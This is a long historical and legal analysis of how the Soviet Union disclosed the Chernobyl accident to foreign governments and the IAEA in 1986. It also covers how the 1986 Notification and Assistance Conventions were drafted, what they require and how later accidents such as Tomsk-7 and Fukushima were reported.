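Soviet officials deliberately tailored their message to each audience. *Chernobyl at 40* (Cassidy, 2026) quotes a Politburo meeting at which Ryzhkov proposed three press releases, one for the Soviet people, one for the allied countries, and one for Western Europe, the United States and Canada. At the same meeting, Gorbachev suggested saying that the plant was under renovation, so that the accident would not reflect badly on Soviet reactors. This was close to the truth, since staff had been shutting Unit 4 down for maintenance.

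The KGB's files in Moscow are closed to nearly everyone, but after reunification Germany opened many of the files of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. Lauren Cassidy, who teaches German and Russian studies at Binghamton University, spent three years reading the Stasi files, which include communications between the two agencies. Both agencies kept detailed records of radiation, people in hospital and contaminated livestock, and only the most senior officials saw the numbers. East Germans were to be told that there was "absolutely no danger". Many of them watched West German television and did not believe this assurance, though they did not fully trust the Western reports either.

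To get rid of the food that East Germans had stopped buying, the Stasi also decided to export more of it to West Germany. The European Community's import ban did not cover East Germany, because the Community treated trade between the two German states as internal. Stasi officials argued that exports would spread the contaminated food so thinly that nobody would eat an unsafe amount. West Germany then began turning back vehicles that were too radioactive, so the Stasi had its junior staff wash them.

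These files show that the KGB and the Stasi exchanged information and that their governments gave similar false assurances. They are weaker evidence that the two agencies planned a joint campaign. East Germany had its own reasons to play down the accident, including its sales of farm produce and its Soviet-built reactors, and could have reached the same policy without instructions.

### Blix in Moscow

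Hans Blix of the IAEA was the first foreign official to obtain a firm commitment from Moscow. When he visited the Soviet Union in the second week of May, Soviet officials flew him over the ruined plant in a helicopter and agreed to send the agency daily radiation readings from seven monitoring stations, most of them near the western border. Blix recalled in his foreword to the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) that by 9 May, when he was in Moscow, they had also said they were willing to give the IAEA information on the accident itself. On 21 May the agency's board of governors decided to hold a meeting of nuclear safety experts.

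Moscow could report to the agency more easily than to the G7, because the agency favoured nuclear power and the discussion would be among engineers. Moscow also had three months to decide what to tell them.

### What the Politburo heard on 3 July

Shcherbina presented his commission's findings to the Politburo on 3 July. The CPSU Politburo's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), a top-secret working record of which long excerpts survive, shows how much the leadership knew before Vienna. (CPSU stands for the Communist Party of the Soviet Union.)

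Shcherbina gave two causes: "very crude" violations of the rules by the staff and "serious flaws" in the reactor's design. He said the staff's mistakes mattered most, but he was also severe about the design. The positive void coefficient, the tendency of steam to speed up the reaction, was twice as large as the designers had projected, and the control rods could make this effect worse as they began to enter the core. Experts working for the commission had concluded that the reactor did not meet modern safety requirements and that an international inspection would lead to its being "ostracized". Shcherbina called RBMK reactors "potentially dangerous" and proposed that the country finish the six already under construction but start no new ones.

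He also named those responsible. They included the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, the institute that designed the reactor, and Legasov's own Kurchatov Institute.

The discussion was heated. Alexander Meshkov, a deputy minister whose ministry had built the reactor, insisted that it was safe if the operators followed the rules. Gorbachev replied that Meshkov had been repeating this for 30 years. Meshkov's minister, Efim Slavsky, called the accident a "hand-made explosion" and blamed a pointless experiment. Legasov conceded that the RBMK fell short of both Soviet and international requirements, and that its weakness had been known for 15 years. He said that he was also to blame, but that one could not call the RBMK a bad machine.

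Gorbachev also asked why they had first heard about the radioactive cloud from the Swedes. Yuri Izrael, the head of the state weather service, replied that the Ukrainian government had received a first report at 11:20 on the Saturday morning. Nikolai Slyunkov, the party leader in Belarus, said that his republic had received nothing. Gorbachev had learned from foreign measurements that his own reporting system did not work, and he was still annoyed about it more than two months later.

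Savranskaya writes in her commentary that the record proves the Politburo knew by July that the reactor's design was at fault, not only the staff. It does, but it also shows that the commission itself put staff errors first among the causes. Soviet officials therefore did not invent the emphasis on human error for their foreign audience in Vienna. Their deception there was narrower and consisted mainly of omissions.

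Moscow gave its public account on 19 July. According to AP, the Politburo blamed gross negligence, put the damage at the equivalent of $2.8 billion and said it had dismissed several senior officials.

### The Vienna review meeting, 25 to 29 August

More than 500 experts from 62 countries and 21 international organisations came to Vienna for the IAEA's review meeting. They filled two rooms, and those in one of them had to watch on closed-circuit television. *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (Gittus, 1986) contains notes on the proceedings taken for the UK Atomic Energy Authority. Blix opened the meeting and promised that nobody would have to endorse a resolution. The chairman, the Swiss nuclear scientist Rudolf Rometsch, said the aim was to understand the accident, apply its lessons at home and improve cooperation.

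Legasov spoke for about five hours. He called the accident a disaster, but said that without nuclear power the Soviet Union could not master the next stage of its development. He showed a video of the sequence of events and described the reactor, its safety systems and the radioactive release. The rules required the operators to shut the reactor down if the equivalent of fewer than 15 control rods remained in the core. Legasov explained that the designers had left this to the operators because they thought an automatic system was more likely to break down than the operators were to fail to act.

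He had brought 27 colleagues and a 382-page report. The USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy's *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (1986) begins by stating that its material comes from the conclusions of the government commission, whose findings about the rods Shcherbina had read to the Politburo. According to *Information on the accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power station*, a published version of the report, the Kurchatov Institute and the institute that designed the reactor helped supply the information. Shcherbina had held both institutes partly responsible for the accident.

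From Tuesday to Thursday the delegates met in four closed working groups. They had submitted nearly a thousand written questions, which a dozen experts combined into a shorter list for the Soviet delegates to answer. Gittus noticed that the Soviets hesitated at first and asked for details of similar accidents in other countries. But the groups completed their programme, and on Friday the four chairmen reported that they now understood the accident in broad outline.

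Praise for the Soviet presentation was almost universal. The IAEA's summary called it "frank and open" and said the results had exceeded expectations. Physics Today's *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (1986) described the report as "very frank". After Legasov killed himself in April 1988, Nuclear Engineering International's *Legasov suicide leaves unanswered questions* recalled the worldwide acclaim he had earned in Vienna.

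The Soviet delegation benefited from low expectations, but it also gave the other delegates a great deal of information. The Soviet experts estimated how much of each radioactive substance had escaped, to within 50 per cent, and reported 203 cases of acute radiation sickness. Legasov said that about half of the country's RBMK reactors were shut down for modifications, which Soviet officials had previously denied. Morris Rosen, the American who directed nuclear safety at the IAEA, used the delegation's dose calculations to estimate that up to 25,000 people in the western Soviet Union might die of cancer over 70 years. He stressed that the figure was theoretical and that the real one could be much lower.

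Most of the delegates had come to learn rather than judge. British officials wanted to confirm what had happened and set up joint work with Soviet experts, and thought the meeting had achieved both, according to notes in the Foreign Office file *Guangdong nuclear power station project at Daya Bay safety* (1986). Legasov told The Christian Science Monitor that he was pleased with the atmosphere of "solidarity, rather than criticism" (*Despite revealing Chernobyl hearings, nagging questions remain*). The newspaper described the closing mood as self-congratulatory.

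### What Vienna heard about the operators and the design

Gittus's summary for the UKAEA says the Soviet delegates admitted that deficiencies in the design had combined with operator errors and deliberate flouting of instructions to cause the accident. The documents covered the void coefficient, and the working groups discussed it at length. But when reporters pressed Legasov about the design, he said its defect was that nobody had foreseen the "awkward and silly actions by the operators". Bryan Edmondson, the British chairman of the working group on the reactor, said that features of the plant had made the effects of the operators' actions considerably worse.

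The Soviet Union lost little by admitting the void coefficient. A spokesman said that week that British engineers had examined an RBMK at Leningrad in 1976, found seven deficiencies, including one that allowed an uncontrollable rise in power, and told their Soviet counterparts. But no foreign expert at the meeting appears to have known about the fault in the control rods, and the Soviet delegates did not mention it. Legasov had been at the July session and had almost certainly heard Shcherbina describe it.

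The IAEA's safety advisers, INSAG, wrote their first report, INSAG-1, with help from Soviet experts in the week after the meeting. The agency's catalogue lists it as an "agreed report". INSAG-1 attributed the accident to "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules", which features of the reactor had amplified. Six years later the advisers revised this account in INSAG-7, drawing on two newer Soviet inquiries. The main changes appear below, beside what Shcherbina had told the Politburo.

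| Point | Politburo, 3 July 1986 | INSAG-1, 1986 | INSAG-7, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Staff mistakes, made worse by design flaws | Human errors, amplified by reactor features | More weight on the design and on weak regulation; staff actions still "most ill judged" |
| Control rods | Could worsen the steam effect as they started to go in | Fault not mentioned | Fault was probably decisive |
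| Running below 700 megawatts of heat | A new rule now requires shutdown | Forbidden at the time | Not forbidden at the time |
| Switching off emergency cooling | Categorically prohibited | A violation | Allowed with the chief engineer's permission, which the staff had |
| Blocking the shutdown linked to the turbines | Against instructions | A violation; this shutdown would have saved the reactor | Required at low power; the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |

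The entry on 700 megawatts is the most damaging to the Soviet experts. They told INSAG in the week after the meeting that the rules had forbidden running the reactor for long at such low power. Shcherbina's words to the Politburo indicate that the rule was introduced after the accident. Some of the experts may have confused the new rule with the old ones, but the mistake made the operators look worse than they were. The Politburo had also been misinformed about emergency cooling and the turbines, so those errors were probably not invented for Vienna.

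INSAG-7 explains why the advisory group had accepted the first account. The group had found it plausible, had no evidence to check the operating rules against, and did not try to work out alternatives. It wrote that INSAG-1 would have been different if the Soviet delegation had revealed the features of the rods, and called it "reprehensible" that the fault had gone uncorrected for so long. However, the group did not retract INSAG-1 and still thought that the staff had broken rules.

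The first account also suited the Western nuclear industry, because an accident caused by reckless operators in an unusual reactor implied little about the safety of plants in France or Britain. A later article in Nuclear Engineering International noted that the industry's spokesmen stressed how different the RBMK was from their own reactors and endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error.

### How far the pressure worked

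Foreign pressure probably led Moscow to explain the accident sooner and in much more detail. It had told the world almost nothing about earlier nuclear accidents, which had not set off alarms abroad. Within two weeks of Chernobyl it promised information, and within four months it delivered hundreds of pages. But Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to explain what had happened. According to notes in Savranskaya's collection, Gorbachev urged the Politburo to inform both the West and the socialist countries, especially because allied countries were running Soviet-supplied reactors. Shcherbina spoke of regaining the nuclear industry's reputation. A government without reactors to sell or a nuclear programme to defend might have told the same critics much less.

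The pressure worked best on matters that foreigners could check, such as the fallout, which they could measure, and the void coefficient, which they already knew about. But they had no way to inspect Soviet hospitals. INSAG-1 reported that about 300 people went to hospital in the first two days with radiation injuries and burns, and that none of the 135,000 evacuees needed hospital treatment for radiation injuries. It did not mention that more than 10,000 people were in hospital on 12 May. Legasov told American television that week that his delegation was presenting only what was "reliable and necessary for the experts", using the word "reliable" as Gorbachev had in May.

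The incomplete Soviet account still helped outsiders discover part of what was missing. In late 1986 Western analysts used the Soviet data on rod positions and the distribution of power in the core to try to reproduce the surge. Some found that steam alone could not easily account for it and proposed that the descending rods had added to the reaction. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at another conference in Vienna in 1987, but a Soviet commission did not set out the effect's earlier discovery at Ignalina until 1991.

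## How were the two 1986 nuclear accident treaties written, and what do they require?

Delegates adopted the Notification Convention and the Assistance Convention about four months after the decision to draft them. They could work that fast because the IAEA had published guidelines on both subjects shortly before Chernobyl. They disagreed mainly over whether governments should have to report accidents with nuclear weapons. The Notification Convention requires a government to warn others quickly, but lets it decide for itself whether its accident matters to other countries.

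### The guidelines of 1984 and 1985

Governments knew before 1986 that they were badly prepared for a major radiation accident. When the IAEA asked in 1982, 44 of 56 countries replied that they might need outside help if one happened, according to *International Nuclear Safety* (1985), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors. Some neighbouring countries had made their own arrangements. The IAEA Bulletin (1986) describes a 1963 Nordic agreement on emergency assistance, the only such agreement that the IAEA had joined. France, which had nuclear weapons, had promised Switzerland in 1979 and West Germany in 1981 to share information, except military secrets, on any event that might spread radiation across the border.

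The IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984), also called INFCIRC/310, dealt with practical questions that can delay a rescue team at a border: who commands it, who pays, who is liable for any damage and whether its equipment can enter duty-free. The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), or INFCIRC/321, dealt with warnings. Neighbouring states could copy from either document when they made agreements with each other, but they were not required to.

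Experts and observers from 19 countries, including the Soviet Union, had met in May 1984 to work out the guidelines on warnings. Soviet officials had therefore taken part in defining a reportable accident two years before Chernobyl.

The drafters of the Notification Convention kept that definition almost word for word. They dropped much of the advice on preparing for an accident.

| Subject | 1985 guidelines | Notification Convention |
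|---|---|---|
| Reportable accident | A possible or actual release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | Nearly the same wording, with a list of the facilities covered |
| Practical test | Notify when a plant's emergency plan calls in outside authorities and its emergency planning zone reaches into the neighbouring state | None |
| Contact points | Reachable 24 hours a day, with frequent tests | Reachable continuously |
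| Data on the accident | A short list | A longer list on the same lines |
| Confidentiality | For all the information exchanged | Only for what the notifying state gives in confidence |
| Joint planning and exercises | Recommended | Left to separate agreements |
| News to the public | At the same time on both sides of the border, as far as possible | No rule |

The practical test in the guidelines would not have helped Sweden, because it was meant for plants near a border and Chernobyl was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest foreign country. The treaty is not limited to plants near a border.

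The drafters also left out the 1984 experts' recommendation that a warning should not normally lead a neighbouring state to protect its people earlier, or more strictly, than the state where the accident happened. After Chernobyl this advice looked unwise, because Poland had decided to give children iodine a week before Kyiv radio advised people to stay indoors.

### Four weeks in Vienna

On 21 May 1986 the IAEA's board asked Blix to convene government experts to draft two agreements urgently, taking the guidelines into account. Several governments claimed some credit for the idea. The Australian expert said his country had made proposals in early May, and the American expert said the United States had made one in 1981, before other countries were ready. In the IAEA's *Record of the Second Plenary Meeting* (1987), Japan's delegate recalled that the G7 leaders in Tokyo had also called for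 a convention on reporting accidents.

Experts from 62 states and representatives of ten international organisations met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August. Ukraine had its own seat, though it was a Soviet republic. L.H.J.B. van Gorkom, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the meeting. The agency's staff had prepared first drafts, which the experts revised in three working groups. They adopted the texts by consensus, so a single determined government could have held them up. They finished ten days before the Vienna review meeting.

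The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) contains both drafts, the rival proposals and the minutes of the last session. Most of the account of the negotiation below comes from those minutes. They are a summary, and delegates at that stage were explaining their positions for the record, so the minutes show each government's final position better than how it reached that position.

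### Should governments have to report weapons accidents?

On 11 August, Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain proposed that the duty to notify should cover any nuclear accident that could be significant for other states. Their wording did not mention nuclear weapons but would have covered accidents involving them. Iran had earlier wanted to name weapons and weapons tests explicitly.

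Iran's expert complained that two countries had blocked both versions. One was the United States, and the other was probably Britain. Australia's expert said that three of the five nuclear-weapon states had favoured the broadest coverage from the start, and China and France were clearly among the three. That leaves Britain and the Soviet Union as candidates for the second country, and the British expert called the eventual compromise "fully in line" with her government's position.

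The American expert argued that weapons accidents and tests were not hazardous enough to the public to need detailed rules, and he also cited national security. He said the United States would report such accidents anyway as a matter of policy, but it opposed any reference to them in the treaty. Until the day before the final session, his instructions were to resist even an implicit reference.

India's expert reasonably replied that if weapons accidents were so unlikely, the nuclear powers would have almost nothing to report and no reason to object. They were also being asked only for immediate notice of an accident, not for secrets. This argument is stronger for accidents than for tests, because if states had been required to report releases from tests, outsiders could have learned something about a weapons programme each time a test leaked.

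On the morning of 15 August, Iran and several other countries asked van Gorkom to try once more. He consulted the nuclear powers and got agreement on a single sentence, which became Article 3. Under it, governments "may notify" others of nuclear accidents that the treaty does not otherwise cover, to limit the radiological consequences. The final session began at 4.30 that afternoon and lasted less than two hours.

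Article 3 adds very little legally, because a government is always free to report its own accidents. Its value was political, because the United States could accept the treaty without a new obligation and the other delegations could press the nuclear powers for public promises. The word "may" does not create a legal duty, although Japan's expert hoped that governments would treat the article as one.

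The experts reacted in very different ways:

- **Soviet Union.** Its expert said the text had created favourable conditions for nuclear powers to report accidents with weapons and nuclear explosions. His country was "prepared to proceed along those lines".
- **China.** It had wanted to cover every accident with effects across a border. Its expert said he would recommend a promise to report weapons accidents voluntarily.
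- **Britain.** It intended to report accidents with nuclear weapons and would make a formal statement in September.
- **France.** Its expert regretted the limit on the treaty's scope, but held that a state could withhold information that might endanger its national security.
- **Sweden.** It accepted the omission "only with the greatest reluctance", and its expert expected the public to ask why weapons were missing.
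- **Italy.** It refused to join the consensus on scope and reserved its position until September. Its main complaint was that a government would not have to report an accident unless it expected significant effects abroad.
- **India.** Its expert said the drafts had "congenital defects" but did not block them.

The compromise left out weapons and tests but still covered military reactors. Article 1 applies to any nuclear reactor "wherever located", which includes reactors at military sites and on submarines. The Australian expert thought no other multilateral treaty imposed legal obligations on both civil and military facilities.

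### The September promises

The IAEA's members met in special session from 24 to 26 September to adopt the treaties. According to the IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987), Shcherbina, speaking for the Soviet Union, said it was prepared to report all nuclear accidents that threatened to release radioactive material into another country. The American energy secretary, John Herrington, promised that the United States would report accidents not covered by Article 1 if they had or might have radiological effects across a border. He also said the session would have been unnecessary if one country had not failed in its international responsibilities.

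China made a similar promise that afternoon. France did too, with the exception for national security that its expert had stated in August. Its minister, Alain Madelin, nevertheless told the conference that secrecy was "the worst policy" and did not work, because detectors had become too good. Peter Walker, the British energy secretary, promised notice of accidents at military installations. This promise was narrower than the British expert's earlier statement about weapons, since the treaty already covered reactors and fuel plants at military installations.

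So all five nuclear powers had promised more than the treaty required, but a government that broke its promise would not be breaking the treaty. In the IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986), which the board sent to the session, the conference merely "takes note" of such declarations.

The conference adopted both treaties on 26 September, and states could sign them the same day. Each needed the consent of only three states to enter into force. The Notification Convention, in full the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), had three by the end of that day and took effect on 27 October. The Assistance Convention followed on 26 February 1987. The Notification Convention now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

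### What the Notification Convention requires

Under Article 1, a government has to report an accident only if three conditions are met. The accident must involve a facility or activity under its jurisdiction or control. Radioactive material must be escaping or likely to escape. The release must also have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". Besides reactors, the treaty covers fuel plants, waste facilities, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, radioactive sources in medicine, industry, farming and research, and radioactive power supplies in spacecraft. Australia's expert understood "accident" to include sabotage and terrorist attacks.

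**Who must be notified, and how soon (Articles 2 and 4).** The government must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the states that the accident affects or may affect physically. It can notify those states directly or through the agency. This first message must give the accident's nature, time and, "where appropriate", exact location. Detailed information must follow "promptly". The IAEA passes the first message to all parties, all its own members, any other state at risk and the relevant international organisations. It provides the details on request.

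**What information (Article 5).** The details include:

- the facility involved, the assumed or established cause, and how the accident is likely to develop;
- the general characteristics of the release, with its quantity, composition and height as far as practicable;
- the weather and water conditions needed to forecast where the material will go;
- relevant measurements from the environment;
- protective measures taken or planned outside the site;
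- how the release will probably behave over time.

A government need only send the information it has at the time, but it must send more as the emergency develops. It may report an "assumed" cause, so it cannot properly wait until it is certain.

**Confidentiality (also Article 5).** Recipients may use the information freely unless the notifying state supplied it in confidence. Argentina's expert said this provision was originally a promise to use the information to protect public health and not for political or commercial ends. He thought the change could make it harder to pass information on or use it for legitimate purposes.

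**Questions and contacts (Articles 6 and 7).** A state that provides information must, "as far as is reasonably practicable", promptly answer further questions from affected parties. Each party must name an authority and a contact point that others can reach at any hour.

**Neighbours and separate agreements (Articles 8 and 9).** A party that has no nuclear activities of its own, but borders a non-party with a nuclear programme, can ask the IAEA to study a radiation monitoring system for it. Neighbours may also make more detailed agreements. Iran wanted the article on such agreements to mention advance planning for emergencies, but dropped the idea when the American expert objected.

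**Disputes and opt-outs (Article 11).** Parties must first try to settle a dispute by consultation. If they have not settled it within a year, either side can take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice. But a state can exempt itself from one or both procedures when it joins. Uzbekistan did so in 2025, according to the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* page in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

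The experts decided not to include a general article on reservations, the statements by which a state limits what it accepts. Egypt's expert pointed out that, under the ordinary rule of international law, states could then make only reservations compatible with the treaty's purpose. He expected arguments about what that purpose was. A party can also withdraw on one year's notice.

### The gaps

The biggest weakness is that the state where the accident happens is the first to judge its significance abroad. The Dutch expert noted that this state must decide both what counts as significant and how likely it is that another country will be harmed. Switzerland, Portugal and Canada complained that "radiological safety significance" was undefined. Governments were already using very different safety standards. In September Blix reported that the level of radioactive iodine at which authorities considered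 milk unfit to drink ranged from 20 becquerels per litre in the German state of Hesse to 2,000 in Britain and Sweden.

Austria, Italy and Switzerland had proposed a more objective test, under which a government would have to notify others whenever an accident made it take emergency measures to protect its own population. Some experts objected that the board had asked only for a treaty on accidents with possible effects across borders. Italy replied that until a government could be sure its accident would not affect others, it ought to warn them.

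The Italian side had the better case, because it is much easier to establish that a government has evacuated a town than to prove what it expected to happen in another country. Italy's test would have produced some unnecessary warnings, but these do much less harm than a missing one. The Dutch expert said that, judging by the discussions, the final text contained an "implicit understanding" to the same effect. But an official deciding whether to notify the IAEA is unlikely to consult the minutes, though a court could if it found the wording unclear.

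The experts also did not set a deadline in hours. "Forthwith" means at once, but a government can argue about when it knew enough for the duty to begin.

The IAEA can pass on a country's report of an accident, but the notification treaty gives it no right to inspect the site or check the information. The treaty sets no penalty for a country that fails to report. It also does not provide for compensation to other countries, although Austria and West Germany pressed for international rules on compensation. Countries that have joined the treaty can complain, and may be able to go to court more than a year later.

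An early draft included a partial remedy, an article requiring affected states to send their own measurements of contamination to the IAEA, which would then have distributed them. According to Argentina's expert, the drafters removed this article because two sources might supply overlapping information. The American expert welcomed the removal, saying that the state responsible for an accident would know most about it and that reports from several states could cause confusion in a crisis. That is reasonable if the responsible state reports, but if it doesn't, other governments have lost the kind of second source that Sweden provided in April 1986.

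The treaty also allows a government to meet all its obligations to foreign states without telling its own citizens, even those living near the plant, about an accident.

Still, Sweden's expert said that the treaty's obligations were the first of their kind among many states at once. Australia's expert thought that governments already had a duty to warn others of environmental danger under customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. If he was right, Moscow had broken the law in April. Even then, the treaty added something, because a government can dispute an unwritten duty much more easily than one in a treaty it has signed.

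### Chernobyl as a test case

If the treaty had been in force in April 1986, with the Soviet Union and its neighbours as parties, would Moscow have had to warn those neighbours, and when?

The accident clearly met the first two conditions of Article 1. Unit 4 was a nuclear reactor, and it began to release radioactive material when it exploded at about 1:23 a.m. on 26 April. Whether the release could be significant abroad is more debatable. During the first day, Moscow could have pointed to reports that the reactor was undamaged. Officials in Pripyat had better information, and the treaty puts the duty on the state as a whole, but it does not specify whose knowledge counts.

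That excuse no longer held after the night of 26 to 27 April, when Moscow learned of the damage and Ryzhkov approved the evacuation of Pripyat. The Dutch expert's interpretation was that a response of this size was enough to make the accident reportable. By the end of 27 April, the cloud had also reached Vilnius, near the Soviet Union's western border.

Under Article 2, Moscow would have had to notify the IAEA and the countries downwind early on 27 April at the latest. Even a message sent at 2 p.m. that day, as the buses were loading in Pripyat, would have reached Sweden 19 hours before the alarm at Forsmark. Sweden would not have had to work out where the radiation came from, and Poland would have had more time to distribute iodine, which works best if taken before exposure or very soon after.

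Moscow's first announcement was the TASS notice at 8 p.m. on 28 April. It was broadcast to the public, not sent to other governments, and it left out most of the information the treaty requires.

| Information under Articles 2 and 5 | What the Politburo heard on 28 April | The TASS notice that evening |
|---|---|---|
| Nature, time and place | An explosion at Unit 4 on 26 April | An accident at Chernobyl, with no date and no mention of an explosion |
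| Assumed cause | An unproven theory that hydrogen had exploded | Nothing |
| Likely development | Unit 4 was lost, and workers still had to contain the source of radiation | One reactor was damaged, and the authorities were dealing with the consequences |
| Movement of the release | The cloud had reached Vilnius; the army thought it was going south and west | Nothing |
| Protective measures | Pripyat had been evacuated | Nothing |

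Under the notification treaty, Moscow would have had to share its best understanding at the time, even if parts of it were wrong, and correct it later. Gorbachev argued in May that the government had published reliable data as soon as it received them, but this defence would not have excused the delay.

A determined government could still have avoided reporting the accident for some time by saying that it did not expect significant doses 900 miles away, and no outsider could have inspected its calculations. Read literally, the duty to answer questions in Article 6 applies to a state that is already providing information, so a Soviet government that had stayed silent might not have had to answer the Swedish ambassador's questions.

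Much of what the Soviet leaders concealed also falls outside the treaty. Article 5 does not cover casualties, so they could have kept the hospital counts secret. They could probably have kept the fault in the control rods secret too. The treaty requires states to report the cause of an accident, but as part of the information that helps other countries limit the radiological consequences, and the main release had been over for two months when Shcherbina described the fault to the Politburo in July. Holding the May Day parade in Kyiv would not have broken any article either.

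### The Assistance Convention

The Assistance Convention follows its model, the 1984 guidelines, more closely. It keeps most of their headings and much of their substance, and turns recommendations into obligations. But it also keeps the principle that no state has to ask for help, give it or accept it.

Any party can request assistance from another party, the IAEA or other international organisations, even if the accident happened in another country. It must say what kind of help it needs. A state that receives a request must decide promptly whether it can help and on what terms. The parties also agree to tell the IAEA in advance, within the limits of their capabilities, what experts and equipment they could make available. The agency passes on requests, provides its own resources and, if asked, coordinates the international effort.

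The requesting state directs the operation on its territory unless the two sides agree otherwise, while the foreign team keeps its own leader. That state must admit the team and its equipment, exempt both from taxes, and protect team members from arrest and prosecution for what they do on duty. Under the guidelines, the requesting state would normally have paid for the help, but the treaty lets helpers work for free or ask for repayment. When considering whether to help for free, they must take into account the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities.

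The rules on damage were more controversial. Except in cases of wilful misconduct, the requesting state may not sue its helpers, must deal with claims that others bring against them, and must compensate them for injuries and lost equipment. Argentina's expert objected that the helpers bore no responsibility for any harm they did, while a country already suffering from an accident had to pay for any harm they suffered. Luxembourg complained that a state that caused an accident could send help to one of its victims and then charge for it. Its expert thought his government was very unlikely to sign.

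These rules protect the helpers because governments may otherwise hesitate to send them. The American expert said that the United States could more easily offer help to countries that accepted the provisions on immunity and damage in full. But states can opt out of much of both sets of provisions when they join, so a helper still has to check what a particular country has accepted. Sweden's expert thought the main benefit was saving time, since governments would not have to negotiate such terms during an emergency.

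The assistance treaty gives foreigners little access to an accident in a secretive country. Helpers must protect confidential information and "make every effort" to coordinate with the host before they tell the public about their work. The host can also request an end to the assistance at any time, after consultation. Moscow turned down other governments' direct offers of help in 1986, and this treaty would have allowed it to do so.

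## Have governments reported nuclear accidents as the 1986 treaty requires?

Apparently no government has ever sent the notice that Article 2 of the Notification Convention requires. Japan came closest after the 2011 Fukushima accident, when it sent the IAEA more than 950 messages, but under Article 3, which is voluntary. In 1993 Russia announced an explosion at a Siberian plutonium plant within about a day. In 2017 it denied causing a radioactive cloud that foreign scientists traced to the Urals, and in 2019 its agencies contradicted each other about a military accident on the White Sea.

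### How a warning reaches other governments

Under the IAEA's procedures, each country names a warning point that can be reached at any hour and has English-speaking staff. It also names an authority to handle news of accidents abroad, and one or more to send messages about accidents at home. The IAEA's 2015 study *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* describes these arrangements.

The agency's Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna keeps specialists on call around the clock. It posts official messages on a restricted website, known since June 2011 as USIE, and asks the World Meteorological Organization's forecasting centres where a release might travel. Staff check that each message is clear, consistent and understood, but not that it is true. IAEA (2011), a report to the agency's board, uses the word "verify" for this check.

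The agency runs this system whether or not a government invokes the 1986 treaties, so a government can use it without admitting that it had a legal duty to report.

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is a tool for telling the public how serious an event is. A rating does not trigger any duty under the Notification Convention. The scale runs from 1 to 7, and events at level 4 or above count as accidents. Only Chernobyl and Fukushima have been rated 7. The country where the event happened proposes the rating, which can change as the country learns more. Japan rated Fukushima 4 at first, 5 after a week and 7 after a month.

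The European Union has a stricter rule. Since a decision of December 1987, a member state must alert the European Commission, and any other members likely to be affected, once it decides on widespread measures to protect its own population from radiation. Austria, Italy and Switzerland had tried and failed to get a similar test into the Notification Convention. The EU rule is also faster, because officials do not first have to work out whether the accident could affect other countries. The alerts go through a system called ECURIE, and a companion network shares readings from thousands of automatic radiation monitors. Russia is not bound by the EU rule.

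### Who has joined

The Notification Convention has 136 parties, of which 132 are states. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's list of parties, in *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, includes all 31 countries that the agency marks as having a working nuclear power station. The most worrying absentee is North Korea, which has reactors and nuclear weapons. Like Afghanistan, it signed in 1986 but never ratified. Azerbaijan and Kenya are also missing, but neither has a power reactor. The latest state to join was Kyrgyzstan, in 2025.

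Nearly every government that could cause a serious nuclear accident has therefore accepted the duty to report one.

### Tomsk-7, 1993

On 6 April 1993 a tank of uranium and plutonium solution exploded at the Siberian Chemical Combine in Tomsk-7, a closed city that had produced plutonium for Soviet weapons. Workers had added nitric acid without mixing it in properly. The acid reacted with organic solvent, and pressure from the reaction burst the tank and blew out part of the building. The wind carried radioactive material north-east, away from the large city of Tomsk, and the fallout contaminated more than 100 square kilometres of thinly populated land. The accident was later rated level 4 on the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES).

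Russia's nuclear ministry announced the explosion within about a day and soon let IAEA experts visit. The treaty probably did not require this, because the site is hundreds of kilometres from any border and the fallout landed nearby. Foreign detectors did not force the announcement either. A secretive industry can evidently report an accident without such pressure, although a blast so close to a big city would have been hard to hide.

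### Fukushima, 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the electricity supply at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in north-eastern Japan. Three reactors lost their cooling and their fuel overheated. Hydrogen from the damaged fuel exploded and wrecked several buildings. Burns (2012), a former general counsel of the US nuclear regulator, writes in the law review article *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* that the radioactive release was far smaller than Chernobyl's.

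The IAEA's own earthquake specialists gave the first warning in Vienna. At 3:42 p.m. Japanese time, 56 minutes after the earthquake, they told the duty officer that four nuclear plants might be damaged. The agency reached Japan's nuclear regulator 39 minutes later. In its first official message, which arrived at 5:45 p.m., Japan mentioned only the Onagawa plant. It named Fukushima Daiichi in a second message an hour later. Three hours before that second message, Fukushima Daiichi's operator had told Japanese officials that the plant had lost power.

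That is a short delay compared with the 67 hours it took Moscow to announce Chernobyl, especially during a disaster that killed more than 15,000 people. The system had faults, though. The IAEA posted an alert that governments were supposed to acknowledge, but many didn't, so its staff had to telephone them. Much of the early information consisted of press releases in Japanese. The Japanese government's emergency headquarters was also publishing useful information, but the agency did not receive it at first because the headquarters was not an official contact point.

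Thirty-seven countries other than Japan also supplied measurements from 22 March 2011 onwards, although the treaty does not require them to. So did the CTBTO, the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban. Four IAEA teams took measurements in Japan, some of them about 20 kilometres from the plant, to help check the Japanese figures.

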